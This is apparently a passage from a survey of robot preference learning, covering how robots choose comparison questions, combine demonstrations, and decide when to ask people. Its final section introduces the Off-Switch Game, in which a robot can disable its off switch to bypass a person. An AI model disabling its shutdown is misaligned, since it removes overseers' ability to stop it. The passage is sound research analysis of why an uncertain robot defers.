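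*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate. If the person is equally likely to prefer any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal favours a question that splits the range in the middle, such as whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. Few people could tell those speeds apart. The paper also proves that a question with two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score. Volume removal had worked in earlier studies only because the optimizer tended to settle on another question before finding this useless one.

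Volume removal can learn real people's preferences if they answer enough questions. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, used it to question ten people about a simulated car and a simulated robot that throws an object towards two baskets. Each person answered 150 questions per task. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for sensible throwing, and the learned weights reflected which basket each person preferred. The study didn't compare volume removal with any other way of choosing questions, so it doesn't show how many of those answers were necessary.

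### Measuring information instead

A better score subtracts the person's uncertainty from the robot's. Bıyık and colleagues choose the question with the highest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer, given w)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If one of two answers has probability p, then:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of an answer with two options is 1 bit when the probability p of either option is 0.5, and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term in the information gain is how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second is how unsure a person who knew their own weights would be about their answer, averaged over the weights that the robot considers possible. Subtracting the second term from the first gives the expected fall in the entropy of the robot's belief about the weights.

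Suppose the robot considers just two sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, and assigns them equal probability. It can ask either of two queries.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of answer A under w₁ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of answer A under w₂ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of answer A, averaged over the belief | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Volume removal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Robot's uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
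| Person's own uncertainty | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

Volume removal scores the two queries equally because it uses only the average chance of each answer. Maximising information gain selects query 1, because answer A would raise the probability of w₁ from 0.5 to 0.9, while either answer to query 2 would leave it at 0.5.

The formula favours questions that people can answer confidently, because a guess teaches the robot nothing. It does this without a separate term for how easy a question is. Whether real people find these questions easy depends on how well the noisy-choice model describes their choices.

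Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly drawn sets of true weights for each task. The software chose from a pool of 500,000 random pairs. They measured progress by the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the weights in the robot's belief, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. The belief approached the true weights faster with information gain in all four tasks. Adding an "about equal" answer helped volume removal considerably, because a pair of identical trajectories was then no longer an optimal question, but information gain still performed better.

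They then tested both scores with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people watching a real Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each score, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier. After the two simulations, they also saw one trajectory planned with each set of learned weights and significantly preferred the one based on information gain. This final test matters more than the results with simulated users, because those users answered according to the same noisy-choice model that the scores assume.

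### Knowing when to stop

As the robot becomes more certain about what the person wants, it learns less from the same question. If it repeats query 1 after the person has answered A, and errors in the two answers are independent, the expected gain is only 0.21 bits. At some point the answer isn't worth the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues therefore give each question a cost, subtract it from the information gain, and stop when the result is negative for every available question. With a cost of 0.3 bits per question, the robot in the example would ask query 1 once and stop.

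The cost can also depend on the question. In the simulations, a question had a lower cost if the two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, since such a question may be easier to interpret. The robots stopped asking close to the point where total gain minus total cost was highest. In real use, somebody has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth, and the theory doesn't help with that decision.

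Bıyık and colleagues prove that the stopping rule is optimal, but only compared with asking a fixed list of further questions. A robot that adapts its questions to the answers can sometimes do better by carrying on. Suppose the robot deducts 0.22 bits for each question, and the robot in the example has already received one answer A. Repeating query 1 is worth 0.21 − 0.22 = −0.01 bits, so the robot stops under the rule. But there is an 18% chance that the person would now answer B, which would return the belief to 50–50 and make asking query 1 once more worth 0.53 − 0.22 = 0.31 bits. The expected value of continuing is therefore −0.01 + 0.18 × 0.31, or about +0.05 bits.

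A surprising answer can thus make a question more valuable than it was before. The 2019 paper included a proof that looking only one question ahead comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. In the journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) state that information gain has no such guarantee, because the proof requires that a question's value never rise as answers come in. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments.

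### Starting from a demonstration

The first few questions are often inefficient because the robot knows almost nothing about what the person wants. A demonstration can fill this gap. Bıyık and colleagues treat it as a noisy choice from all possible trajectories and use it to form the initial belief:

initial P(w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ(demonstration)) × P(w)

They set β low, at 0.02 in most experiments, because people often demonstrate badly. With a low β, the demonstration makes some directions of the weights more likely without ruling any out, and comparison queries then refine the belief.

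In simulations, a robot that started from one demonstration and then asked for 10 comparisons learned the weights as accurately as one that used only comparisons and asked for 30 in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with the Fetch arm. One demonstration replaced 10 to 25 questions. On the Fetch task, however, a robot that started from three demonstrations learned more slowly than one that started from a single demonstration, though still faster than one that started from none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations on that task. Several poor ones can make the robot confident in the wrong weights, and it then needs extra answers to correct them.

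It is better to collect the demonstration before the comparisons. The demonstration contains the same information either way, but if it comes first, the robot can use it to choose better questions. In simulations, this order was consistently better, but only by a small margin.

The researchers also asked 15 people to train a real Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and keeping its arm low. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants judged that the robot did the task better when trained with comparisons, and most preferred that way of training. Several robots trained only on demonstrations didn't try to reach the goal. They had learned too large a weight on avoiding the obstacle, so they stayed away when the obstacle was closer to them than in training.

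Yet participants did not find the combined method significantly easier to use, even though many had struggled to steer the robot from a keyboard. Several complained about waiting for the software to generate questions, which took about 45 seconds each, or more than 11 minutes for all 15. These questions also came from volume removal, and one participant found the pairs hard to evaluate.

### Asking in batches

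The person has to wait between questions because the software updates its belief and searches for a new pair after every answer. It can instead choose ten questions at once and update only after it has all ten answers. Several people with similar preferences can also answer different questions from the batch at the same time. But later questions in a batch can't use the answers to earlier ones, so a batch usually needs more questions to reach the same accuracy.

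Choosing the ten questions with the highest information gain works badly because they tend to be nearly identical. If the best question compares a path 10 cm from a laptop with one 30 cm away, the next best may compare 11 cm with 30 cm. Finding the ideal batch is also impractical, because even a pool narrowed to 200 good questions allows more than 2 × 10¹⁶ batches of ten.

Biyik and colleagues tested several shortcuts. One of them, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the less informative one until ten are left. Their most successful method uses a determinantal point process, a mathematical tool for selecting varied sets. In its simplest form, the score for a pair of questions is:

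score = (g₁ × g₂)² × (1 − s²)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the information gains of the two questions, and s is their similarity, from 0 for unrelated questions to 1 for identical ones. Two questions with information gains of 0.5 bits each and a similarity of 0.9 score about 0.012. If the second question's gain is only 0.4 bits but the similarity is 0.1, the score is about 0.040, so the more varied pair scores higher. The software builds the batch one question at a time, always adding the question that most increases the score of the whole set.

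This method learned faster per question than the other batch methods in four of five simulated tasks, and successive elimination learned fastest in the fifth. Batches also cut the average time to generate a question to between 3 and 4 seconds. Generating questions one at a time took from 36 seconds per question for the driving task to 146 seconds for a simulated swimmer.

Batching accounted for only part of the difference, because the batch methods picked from a ready-made pool of 500,000 pairs while the one-at-a-time method searched through all possible robot actions. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the comparison. They argue that batches would still be faster if both methods used the same pool, because the software would resample the belief and score the pool only once per ten questions. They also suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them over time, since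 the robot learns the most from the early answers.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

All these methods assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If a robot hands someone a cup, the person may want the cup to stop about 40 cm away, because any closer feels threatening and any further makes them stretch. A weighted sum with distance as its only feature can't express this, since it always gives the highest reward to either the smallest or the largest distance. A designer could add a feature for how far the cup is from 40 cm, but would have to know the preferred distance in advance.

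A Gaussian process avoids the need for such a feature. It is a probability distribution over smooth reward functions, in which trajectories with similar features tend to have similar rewards. Each comparison raises the probability of functions that fit the answer, so the robot can learn that 40 cm is best even if nobody listed it as a possibility. Information gain works as before, except that the software samples whole functions from the current distribution instead of sets of weights. Fitting a Gaussian process takes a lot of computation, which is one reason Biyik and colleagues recommend batches for such models. Adding demonstrations is also more complicated than with a weighted sum.

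Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested both kinds of reward on simulated users of assistive robots such as exoskeletons, powered frames that help people move. The weighted sum stopped improving when it still got more than 10% of preferences wrong, while the Gaussian process kept improving. This comparison favoured the Gaussian process because the researchers had drawn the simulated users' rewards from Gaussian processes. But the Gaussian process also worked on three other kinds of simulated user, with errors of about 6% to 8% after 1,000 questions.

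Neural networks are more flexible still, and they can learn from images. But maintaining a belief over their parameters is difficult. Even a small network with two layers of 64 units has more than 4,000 parameters, and a table of how the uncertainty in each one relates to the others has more than 16 million entries. The common workaround is to train an ensemble of perhaps five networks separately and treat their disagreements as uncertainty. This multiplies the training time and only roughly approximates a full belief.

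*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents an alternative called PreferenceEKF. The software first trains one network on a small set of answers and records how its parameters change. It then finds the 200 directions that best describe those changes and keeps a belief only over movements along them, which reduces the table to 40,000 entries. After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking uncertain quantities, updates the belief without reprocessing earlier answers. To score a question, the software samples 100 points from the belief, converts each into a complete network, and computes the information gain.

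On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, PreferenceEKF predicted new answers at least as well as four other methods of representing uncertainty in a network. It ran about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks and more than 40 times faster than the slowest method. However, robots trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever method was used. The main benefits so far are therefore faster computation and better predictions of people's answers.

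### Changing the scene as well as the trajectories

Like the questions put to designers, comparison queries can't reveal a preference that the scene never tests, such as how much a person cares about a laptop that is in another room. *CRED* (2025), short for counterfactual reasoning and environment design, therefore varies the environment as well, as He and Dragan's method did for designers. It samples several sets of weights from the belief and plans the best trajectory for each one. Each candidate is therefore what the person would want if those weights were correct, whereas random actions may produce two trajectories that nobody would want. *CRED* also searches for environments in which these trajectories differ in informative ways. For the coffee robot, this could be a kitchen where the laptop lies directly between the cabinet and the table. This search again requires additional planning,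 and the person has to be able to make sense of a question about behaviour in a room that doesn't exist.

### When choosing beats asking at random

Random questions are the natural baseline because they take no time to choose and don't depend on the robot's current belief. In Park and Collins's simulations, the robot learned how 30 simulated users valued eight outcomes, and the researchers counted how many questions it needed to predict 90% of preferences correctly.

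| Way of choosing questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| At random | 958 |
| Information gain | 563 |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 |

Boundary lookahead is their own method. An exoskeleton can't show its wearer two finished trajectories to compare. The wearer has to try each setting, and the robot doesn't know beforehand how a setting will affect that person's body. The robot must therefore learn two models at once, one of the outcomes each setting produces and one of how much the person values those outcomes. Boundary lookahead considers what the robot might observe if the person tried a particular setting, and how both models would change as a result. It then picks the setting expected to leave the least uncertainty about a group of other settings for which the robot can't yet predict the person's preference.

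If each question takes two minutes, boundary lookahead saves about 18 hours compared with random questions, because it needs 545 fewer. But the remaining 413 questions would still take almost 14 hours, which few people would accept. Most of the effort goes into telling apart behaviours with similar rewards. When the test included only pairs whose rewards differed by at least 8% of the full scale, boundary lookahead reached 10% error after about 50 questions. A robot that can tolerate mistakes about near-ties therefore needs far fewer answers, whichever rule it uses to choose questions.

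Plain information gain didn't always beat random questions. It did worse on the pairs that were easiest to tell apart, and it needed more questions than random with the largest number of outcomes Park and Collins tested. They suggest that with many outcomes, large regions have almost no data, and functions sampled from the belief differ there only because each extrapolates differently. Information gain favours questions about these differences, even if resolving them does little to improve predictions elsewhere, while random questions cover the space more evenly.

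This result is a reason not to assume that a method that works with four features will work with many more. It doesn't show that information gain fails for every robot with many features, because the researchers increased the number of robot settings together with the number of outcomes, and the robot had to guess what outcome each new setting would produce. An arm that can calculate the features of a trajectory before showing it doesn't have to guess. The study also involved no real people.

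The score used to choose questions also matters. Zhou and Biyik tried three scores with each of their five ways of representing uncertainty: information gain, disagreement between models, and the entropy of the answer. Information gain was the only score with which all five learned at least as much from chosen questions as from random ones. The entropy score has the same weakness as volume removal, because it rewards any question whose answer is hard to predict, including one the person would have to guess.

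Actively choosing comparisons also can't make up for a wrong model of who is answering. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd of human annotators, none of the methods predicted preferences well. They attribute the poor predictions to differences between the annotators, which a belief centred on one reward function can't represent.

Computing time can also reverse the ranking. Biyik and colleagues compared methods by how much the robot had learned after the first four minutes, as well as by the number of questions. Batches were clearly ahead of both random questions and questions generated one at a time. If finding a perfect question takes a minute and the person can answer a random one in five seconds, random questions may teach the robot more in the same time.

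Choosing questions actively is therefore most useful when answers are hard to get, the robot can quickly predict the features of the behaviours it will show, and a person's preferences depend on a moderate number of those features. Under those conditions, information gain is the best-supported score for choosing questions, preferably after a demonstration, and with questions chosen in batches if the search is slow. If answers are easy to get, or if the reward has many dimensions and the robot has little data about most of them, random questions may work as well. A developer can compare the two methods in advance on simulated users, but the test will favour active choice too much if those users follow the robot's own model of how people answer.

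## How people answer a robot's questions

Information gain measures how much an answer should teach the robot, assuming that the person understands the question and is willing to answer it. Researchers were already testing both assumptions on people in the early 2010s. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak et al., 2010) found that people preferred teaching a robot that asked questions to teaching one that only received lessons. They also considered the robot more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach when it asked questions. But people sometimes ignored a robot's question, particularly if they thought it was a bad one. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) therefore investigated what makes a question good.

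### Three kinds of question

Cakmak and Thomaz compared three kinds of question. In a label query, the robot performs the task and asks whether it did so correctly. In a demonstration query, it moves to a starting position and asks the person to show it what to do from there. In a feature query, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether it may pour from different heights.

In the first experiment, 12 people took the role of the learner. Each person watched videos of simple tasks with blocks, asked whatever they liked, and then tried the tasks. They asked about 41 questions each, of which 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries. Most of the questions (81%) were yes-or-no questions.

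Another 18 people then taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda. Simon asked two scripted questions of each kind.

| Question | Average time to ask | Average time to answer | Participants who found it smartest | Participants who found it easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 | 10 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 | 3 |
| Feature | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 | 5 |

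Feature queries got 72% of the votes for smartness. Label queries got 56% of the votes for ease, but the differences were not statistically significant. Each kind of question was always paired with one particular skill, so the skills may explain some of the differences between the questions. Feature queries were also harder to understand, and the experimenter had to repeat them for several participants.

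Simple answers could leave out important conditions. One participant said yes to the robot Simon but wrote in the questionnaire that the answer was true only for a full box of cereal. Some participants did not trust the robot to understand such a condition.

A comparison query resembles a label query because the person judges whole trajectories, and the robot can't tell from the answer which aspect of the behaviour decided it. A question that names a feature would help, but the robot first has to work out which feature to name. Simon didn't have to do this because its questions were scripted.

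### Finding what the demonstrations left out

Suppose someone shows a robot arm how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The arm passes 10 cm from a laptop in one demonstration and 60 cm from it in another. Either the person doesn't care about the laptop, or they care but weren't paying attention to it. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes they don't care and gives the laptop little weight. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for detecting such underspecified features and asking the person about them.

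Their model replaces the single β of the noisy-choice model with a separate one for each feature, which represents how much attention the person paid to it:

P(demonstration) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ)

If the β for the laptop is zero, the laptop's weight drops out of the formula. Every value of the weight then fits the demonstrations equally well, so the robot needs new evidence. The method works as follows:

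1. A language model, GPT-5.2, removes features that don't matter for the task, such as the distance to an apple.
2. The software measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
3. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators, some of whom tried to optimize the feature and some of whom ignored it. Bayes' rule then gives the set of features that the person most probably neglected.
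4. The robot names these features and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
5. When it learns the reward, the software assumes a high β for the named features in the new demonstrations and a low β for the others. For the original demonstrations, it does the reverse.

The simulated demonstrators are necessary because a spread of 50 cm may be normal for one feature and unusual for another. If a spread that wide were ten times as common among demonstrators who ignored the laptop as among those who avoided it, observing it would be 10-to-1 evidence that a demonstrator had ignored the laptop.

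Twelve people tested the approach by guiding a real Franka arm by hand. The researchers told them all four objectives: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics, and away from people. In one condition, the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first carried out its current plan so that participants could see what was wrong. In the third, it named the underspecified feature.

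Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test trajectories. The new demonstrations made the reward worse in the other two conditions, by 0.018 without guidance and 0.016 after the robot showed its plan. The differences are small but statistically significant.

The explanation didn't achieve this by itself. Without the weighting in step 5, even the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the reward worse, by 0.017. With the weighting applied in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. However, the weighting assumes that the person was attending to one particular feature, which the robot has good reason to assume only if it asked them to. Much of the explanation's value therefore seems to lie in determining how the software should interpret the demonstrations.

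Participants followed the explanation. When the robot asked about the distance to people, the distance participants kept from the laptop varied over three times as much as it did without guidance. But the wording was ambiguous. When told that the robot was uncertain about "distance to the laptop", some participants demonstrated a safe working distance, while others moved the mug as far away as they could. These demonstrations shifted the learned weight in opposite directions.

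Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce workload, which averaged 25.6 out of 100, compared with 28.1 and 28.3 in the other conditions. Participants had to push the same arm through the same movement either way. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred seeing the robot's plan, and two preferred no guidance. One person who preferred seeing the plan found it easier to make a small change to an existing path.

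### Comparison queries about neglected features

Asking for more demonstrations puts the work back on a person who has already struggled to convey the feature. In a later study, Merker and colleagues used the same detection method but had the robot ask comparison questions instead.

The standard approach is to form a belief about the weights from the demonstrations and then choose questions by information gain. But if the person neglected the laptop, this belief may assign high probability to a wrong weight, and the robot would use its early questions to correct the error. Merker and colleagues therefore edit the belief before the first question. Their software approximates the belief with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a centre and a spread for each weight, and treats three groups of features differently.

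| Feature | Example | Centre of the belief about its weight | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well taught | How upright the cup stays | As learned from the demonstrations | As learned from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | Distance to the person | Reset | None, so all values are equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | Distance to an apple | Zero | Higher when the language model is surer that the feature is irrelevant |

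GPT-5.2 judges each irrelevant feature ten times. The software measures confidence as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. If eight of the ten judgements call the apple irrelevant, the software gives the apple's weight a precision of 0.8 times the median for the well-taught features. If that median is 25, the precision is 20, so the weight probably lies within about 0.22 of zero.

The rule for choosing questions does not need to change. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is about the distance to the person, so the pairs with the highest information gain are those that differ in that distance.

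In simulation, a robot arm carried either a coffee cup past a laptop or a sharp utensil past a stove, with a person nearby in both cases. Each run began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the new prior raised the reward by an average of 13.0% over standard querying after 5 questions and 11.3% after 10. The largest gain was 30.8%, after 4 questions about the utensil.

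Setting only the irrelevant weights close to zero also beat the standard method, but by less, so much of the benefit came from discarding what the demonstrations implied about the neglected features. But when the software wrongly classified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information, and the robot did worse until the answers made up for the loss.

Merker and colleagues also ran some of the learned trajectories on a real robot arm carrying a knife in a kitchen. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to a cat, the knife still passed substantially closer to the cat after ten standard queries than after ten queries with the new prior.

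### Telling people what to look at

The robot can also tell the person which feature a question is about. A second group of 12 people answered questions with and without the new prior, and with and without an explanation. In the explanation, the robot named the underspecified feature and asked participants to focus on it while comparing the two trajectories. Each participant answered 80 questions, ten for each of two tasks in each of the four conditions.

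Both the prior and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions (p < 0.001 for each). Each helped about the same amount when used alone. Together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002), probably because the person was then paying attention to the feature the robot had chosen to ask about.

| Prior | Explanation | Workload out of 100 | Mean preference rank (1 is best) |
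|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| New | No | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard | Yes | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| New | Yes | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The explanations reduced workload, made the questions easier to answer, and made their purpose easier to understand. The new prior had no effect on workload. Participants also tended to rank the conditions with explanations higher, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.231). One participant found the robot easier to teach after hearing what it was unclear about. Another was unsure how much to prioritize the feature named in the explanation over the others, and a third had liked balancing the features without an explanation.

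These two participants had a point, because an answer about one feature doesn't show how to trade it off against the others. In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the reward later fell as more answers came in because the weight on the named feature grew at the expense of the others. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the focus as the robot becomes more certain, but they leave open when to do this and whether changing the instructions would confuse people.

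Adding explanations to standard querying eventually lowered the reward in simulations but raised it in the human study. Without an explanation, a simulated person considers every feature in every answer, so narrowing their attention can only remove information. Real people, however, find it hard to keep track of four features at once. Simulated users may therefore be a poor test of methods meant to make questions easier to answer.

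The study supplied the correct underspecified feature, so its results show what explanations can do when a robot has identified that feature correctly. A robot that named the wrong feature would draw people's attention away from the real gap. Also, a simulated teacher gave the original demonstrations, and the researchers told the participants which objectives to pursue.

### The effort of comparing and demonstrating

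Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Merker and colleagues compared the ratings of those who answered questions with explanations to the ratings of the earlier group, who had guided the arm after an explanation.

| Measure (out of 100) | Comparisons | Demonstrations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
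| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

As expected, clicking a button takes less physical effort than pushing a robot arm. The overall difference also favours comparisons, but with 12 people in each group it could easily be due to chance. Different people used each method, and they did different amounts of teaching, with ten comparisons or three demonstrations per task. The study therefore supports using comparisons when moving the arm is hard work, but it doesn't show that they are less mentally tiring.

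Comparisons don't necessarily save time either. Simon took about 14 seconds to perform a skill in a label query. At that speed, performing two versions and waiting 3 seconds for an answer would take about 31 seconds, the same as asking for and receiving a demonstration. Bıyık and colleagues found in simulation that one demonstration can replace many comparisons, so starting with a demonstration is usually quicker for someone who can give a reasonably good one.

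A screen can play both trajectories at once, which is faster and safer than running them on a robot. Merker and colleagues showed their queries in simulation because a real arm can't safely carry out arbitrary trajectories near a person. If the dangerous trajectories were filtered out, the robot would never ask about bad behaviour and might learn to score it too highly.

### Informative questions that show no progress

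People can feel that their teaching isn't working even when the robot's questions are easy to answer. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to choosing questions by information gain, which favours trajectories that the robot currently scores about equally but the person can easily tell apart.

Suppose a robot scores trajectories on two features, scaled so that 0 is the middle of each range, and it estimates their weights as 0.8 and 0.6. A trajectory with feature values of 0.8 and 0.6 earns a reward of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, which is the best possible in this example. For its next question, the robot might choose one trajectory with values of 0.6 and −0.8 and another with −0.6 and 0.8. The two trajectories are very different, but both earn a reward of 0.

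If the robot's estimate is nearly right, both trajectories are mediocre for the person too. So a person who has taught the robot well may see no improvement in its behaviour, even though it could now do the task almost perfectly.

CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, has the opposite problem. It draws a set of trajectories from a bell-shaped distribution, asks the person to rank them, and moves the distribution towards the ones ranked highest. The trajectories improve but tend to look alike, which makes them hard to rank. Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG, draws many trajectories from the same distribution, sorts them into a few clusters, and shows the person the centre of each cluster. The spacing between clusters keeps the options distinct without the computation needed for information gain.

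The methods were tested on 100 simulated users, who each ranked sets of four trajectories 30 times. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, averaged over the session.

| Number of features | Alignment, information gain | Alignment, CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

Information gain learned more accurately than CMA-ES-IG with 4 or 8 features, but less accurately with 16 or 32. Park and Collins saw a similar weakness in information gain when there were many outcomes to learn about. CMA-ES-IG showed users better trajectories at every feature count. With 32 features, it generated a question in about 5 milliseconds, while information gain took more than 6 seconds.

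Fourteen people then taught a robot arm how to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and taught a small tabletop robot called Blossom to express emotions through gestures. They taught both robots by ranking three behaviours at a time. They rated how much the robot adapted to them on a scale from 0 to 8, giving CMA-ES-IG 5.18, plain CMA-ES 4.69 and information gain 4.48. They found CMA-ES-IG easier to use than plain CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain. Overall, they liked CMA-ES-IG best and information gain least.

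Participants ranked information gain last even though the interface had a button that showed the best behaviour the robot had learned. Showing people this behaviour occasionally may therefore not be enough to solve the problem. The study doesn't establish which method learned people's preferences most accurately, because nobody could observe their true preferences. Still, a modest loss of accuracy may be worthwhile if people would otherwise stop answering.

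### Questions about what people remember

Sometimes the robot needs to know which object a person means, not how to move. If someone asks for a drink and there are several on the table, the robot can ask about an attribute such as colour, and it can again use information gain to choose the attribute. With four equally likely drinks, asking about colour gains 2 bits if every drink is a different colour. Asking about size gains only about 0.8 bits if one drink is large and the other three are small.

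Two attributes can have the same information gain even though people remember one much better than the other. For *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) asked 1,200 people to look at a picture of an object, close it, and rank the object's attributes by how memorable and useful for identification they were. Text ranked first for books, drinks and treats, colour for cups and trash cans, and shape for stuffed toys, which had no text. Size ranked last in every category. Their method picks the attribute with the highest information gain and uses the survey to break ties.

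Researchers compared one method of generating questions with two others, all using Gemini 3.0 Pro, on photographs of ambiguous scenes. Crowd workers answered one question from each method and ranked the questions by ease, with 1 the easiest.

| How the question was chosen | Correct object identified | Mean rank for ease |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked freely | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model picked one attribute | 73.7% | 1.97 |
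| Information gain and the survey | 88.5% | 1.36 |

When the model could ask freely, it often listed several objects and attributes. When it had to choose a single attribute, it might ask which colour of book the person wanted, whereas the new method would ask whether they wanted the red, orange or white one.

The results favour the method as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of memorability, because none of the alternatives used information gain without the survey. The researchers also chose scenes in which one good question was enough, and participants could see the picture while answering. Memory should matter more when someone asks for an object in another room, but the study didn't test this.

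### Yes-or-no questions

*ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduced the person's task further, to answering yes or no. In the simulations, a robot had to find one particular object, such as a cabinet, in a building with several similar ones. An existing system, AIUTA, asked open-ended questions about each cabinet it came across and often chose the wrong one. ProCompNav first tries to collect at least five candidates. It then looks for an attribute that only some of them have, such as a red box nearby, and asks whether the person's cabinet has it. It discards the candidates that don't fit the answer.

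On one part of the benchmark, ProCompNav found the right object in 23.7% of episodes, compared with 10.5% for AIUTA. A version that collected candidates first but asked open-ended questions reached 17.5%, so both changes helped. In 69% of ProCompNav's failures, the robot had never added the right object to its list, so its questions didn't cause those failures.

Kwon and colleagues then asked 20 people to answer both kinds of question about pictured objects. The median response time was 2.69 seconds for yes-or-no questions and 9.25 seconds for open-ended ones, and all 20 participants preferred yes-or-no questions. This is much stronger evidence of a preference than Cakmak and Thomaz found for any kind of question. It doesn't show that shorter questions are always better, since participants could see a picture of the object and seldom needed to qualify an answer.

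The study also found that real people gave much shorter answers than the simulated users did. In the simulations, a language model played the person, and its answers to open-ended questions averaged more than 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per episode. Real participants, who wrote in Korean, answered 89% of open-ended questions in three words or fewer. The simulations therefore greatly exaggerated how much less people would type if the robot asked yes-or-no questions instead.

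Short answers also leave less room for error. Reversing 20% of the yes-or-no answers lowered ProCompNav's success rate from 23.7% to 17.1%. ProCompNav can't recover an object once a wrong answer has removed it. The version that collected candidates but asked open-ended questions had a success rate of 16.9% when one detail was wrong in 20% of its answers, barely changed because the rest of each answer was still useful. Replacing 20% of ProCompNav's answers with "I don't know" lowered its success rate only to 21.2%, since the robot could ask about something else. It is therefore safer to let people say they are unsure than to force them to guess.

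In another study with 20 participants, 14 preferred to wait longer and then answer three questions in a row, and 6 preferred to answer them at intervals. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

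## Deciding when to ask during a shared task

A robot in the middle of a shared task has to decide at each step whether to ask a question or act on its best guess. Even a question that takes three seconds to answer can interrupt someone draining hot pasta, and the answer may not change what the robot does.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a robot clearing a desk finds a sheet of handwritten notes. Throwing the sheet away is worth +10 to the owner if it is rubbish and −10 if the owner still needs it, and leaving it there is worth 0. The robot believes there is a 60% chance that it is rubbish, so throwing it away is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot asks first and the owner answers correctly, it throws the sheet away only when it is rubbish, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The answer therefore adds 4, and the robot should ask if the interruption would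 take away less than that.

This quantity is the value of information, a standard idea in decision theory:

value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking. If it believes that the sheet is definitely rubbish, it expects 10 whether it asks or not, even if its belief is wrong. The person's mistakes also lower the value of asking. If the owner answers wrongly 20% of the time, the answer is worth 2 instead of 4. At an error rate of 40% it is worth nothing, because even after the owner says to keep the sheet, the robot should think the sheet is as likely to be rubbish as not.

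### Why an uncertain robot leaves its off switch alone

The same reasoning applies when a person can switch the robot off. In the game analysed by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot has three options. It can act in a way that bypasses the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can announce its plan and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is:

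Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here U is what the planned action is worth to the person, E is the average over the robot's belief, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the set-up as a game in which chance first picks U, which the person sees but the robot doesn't.

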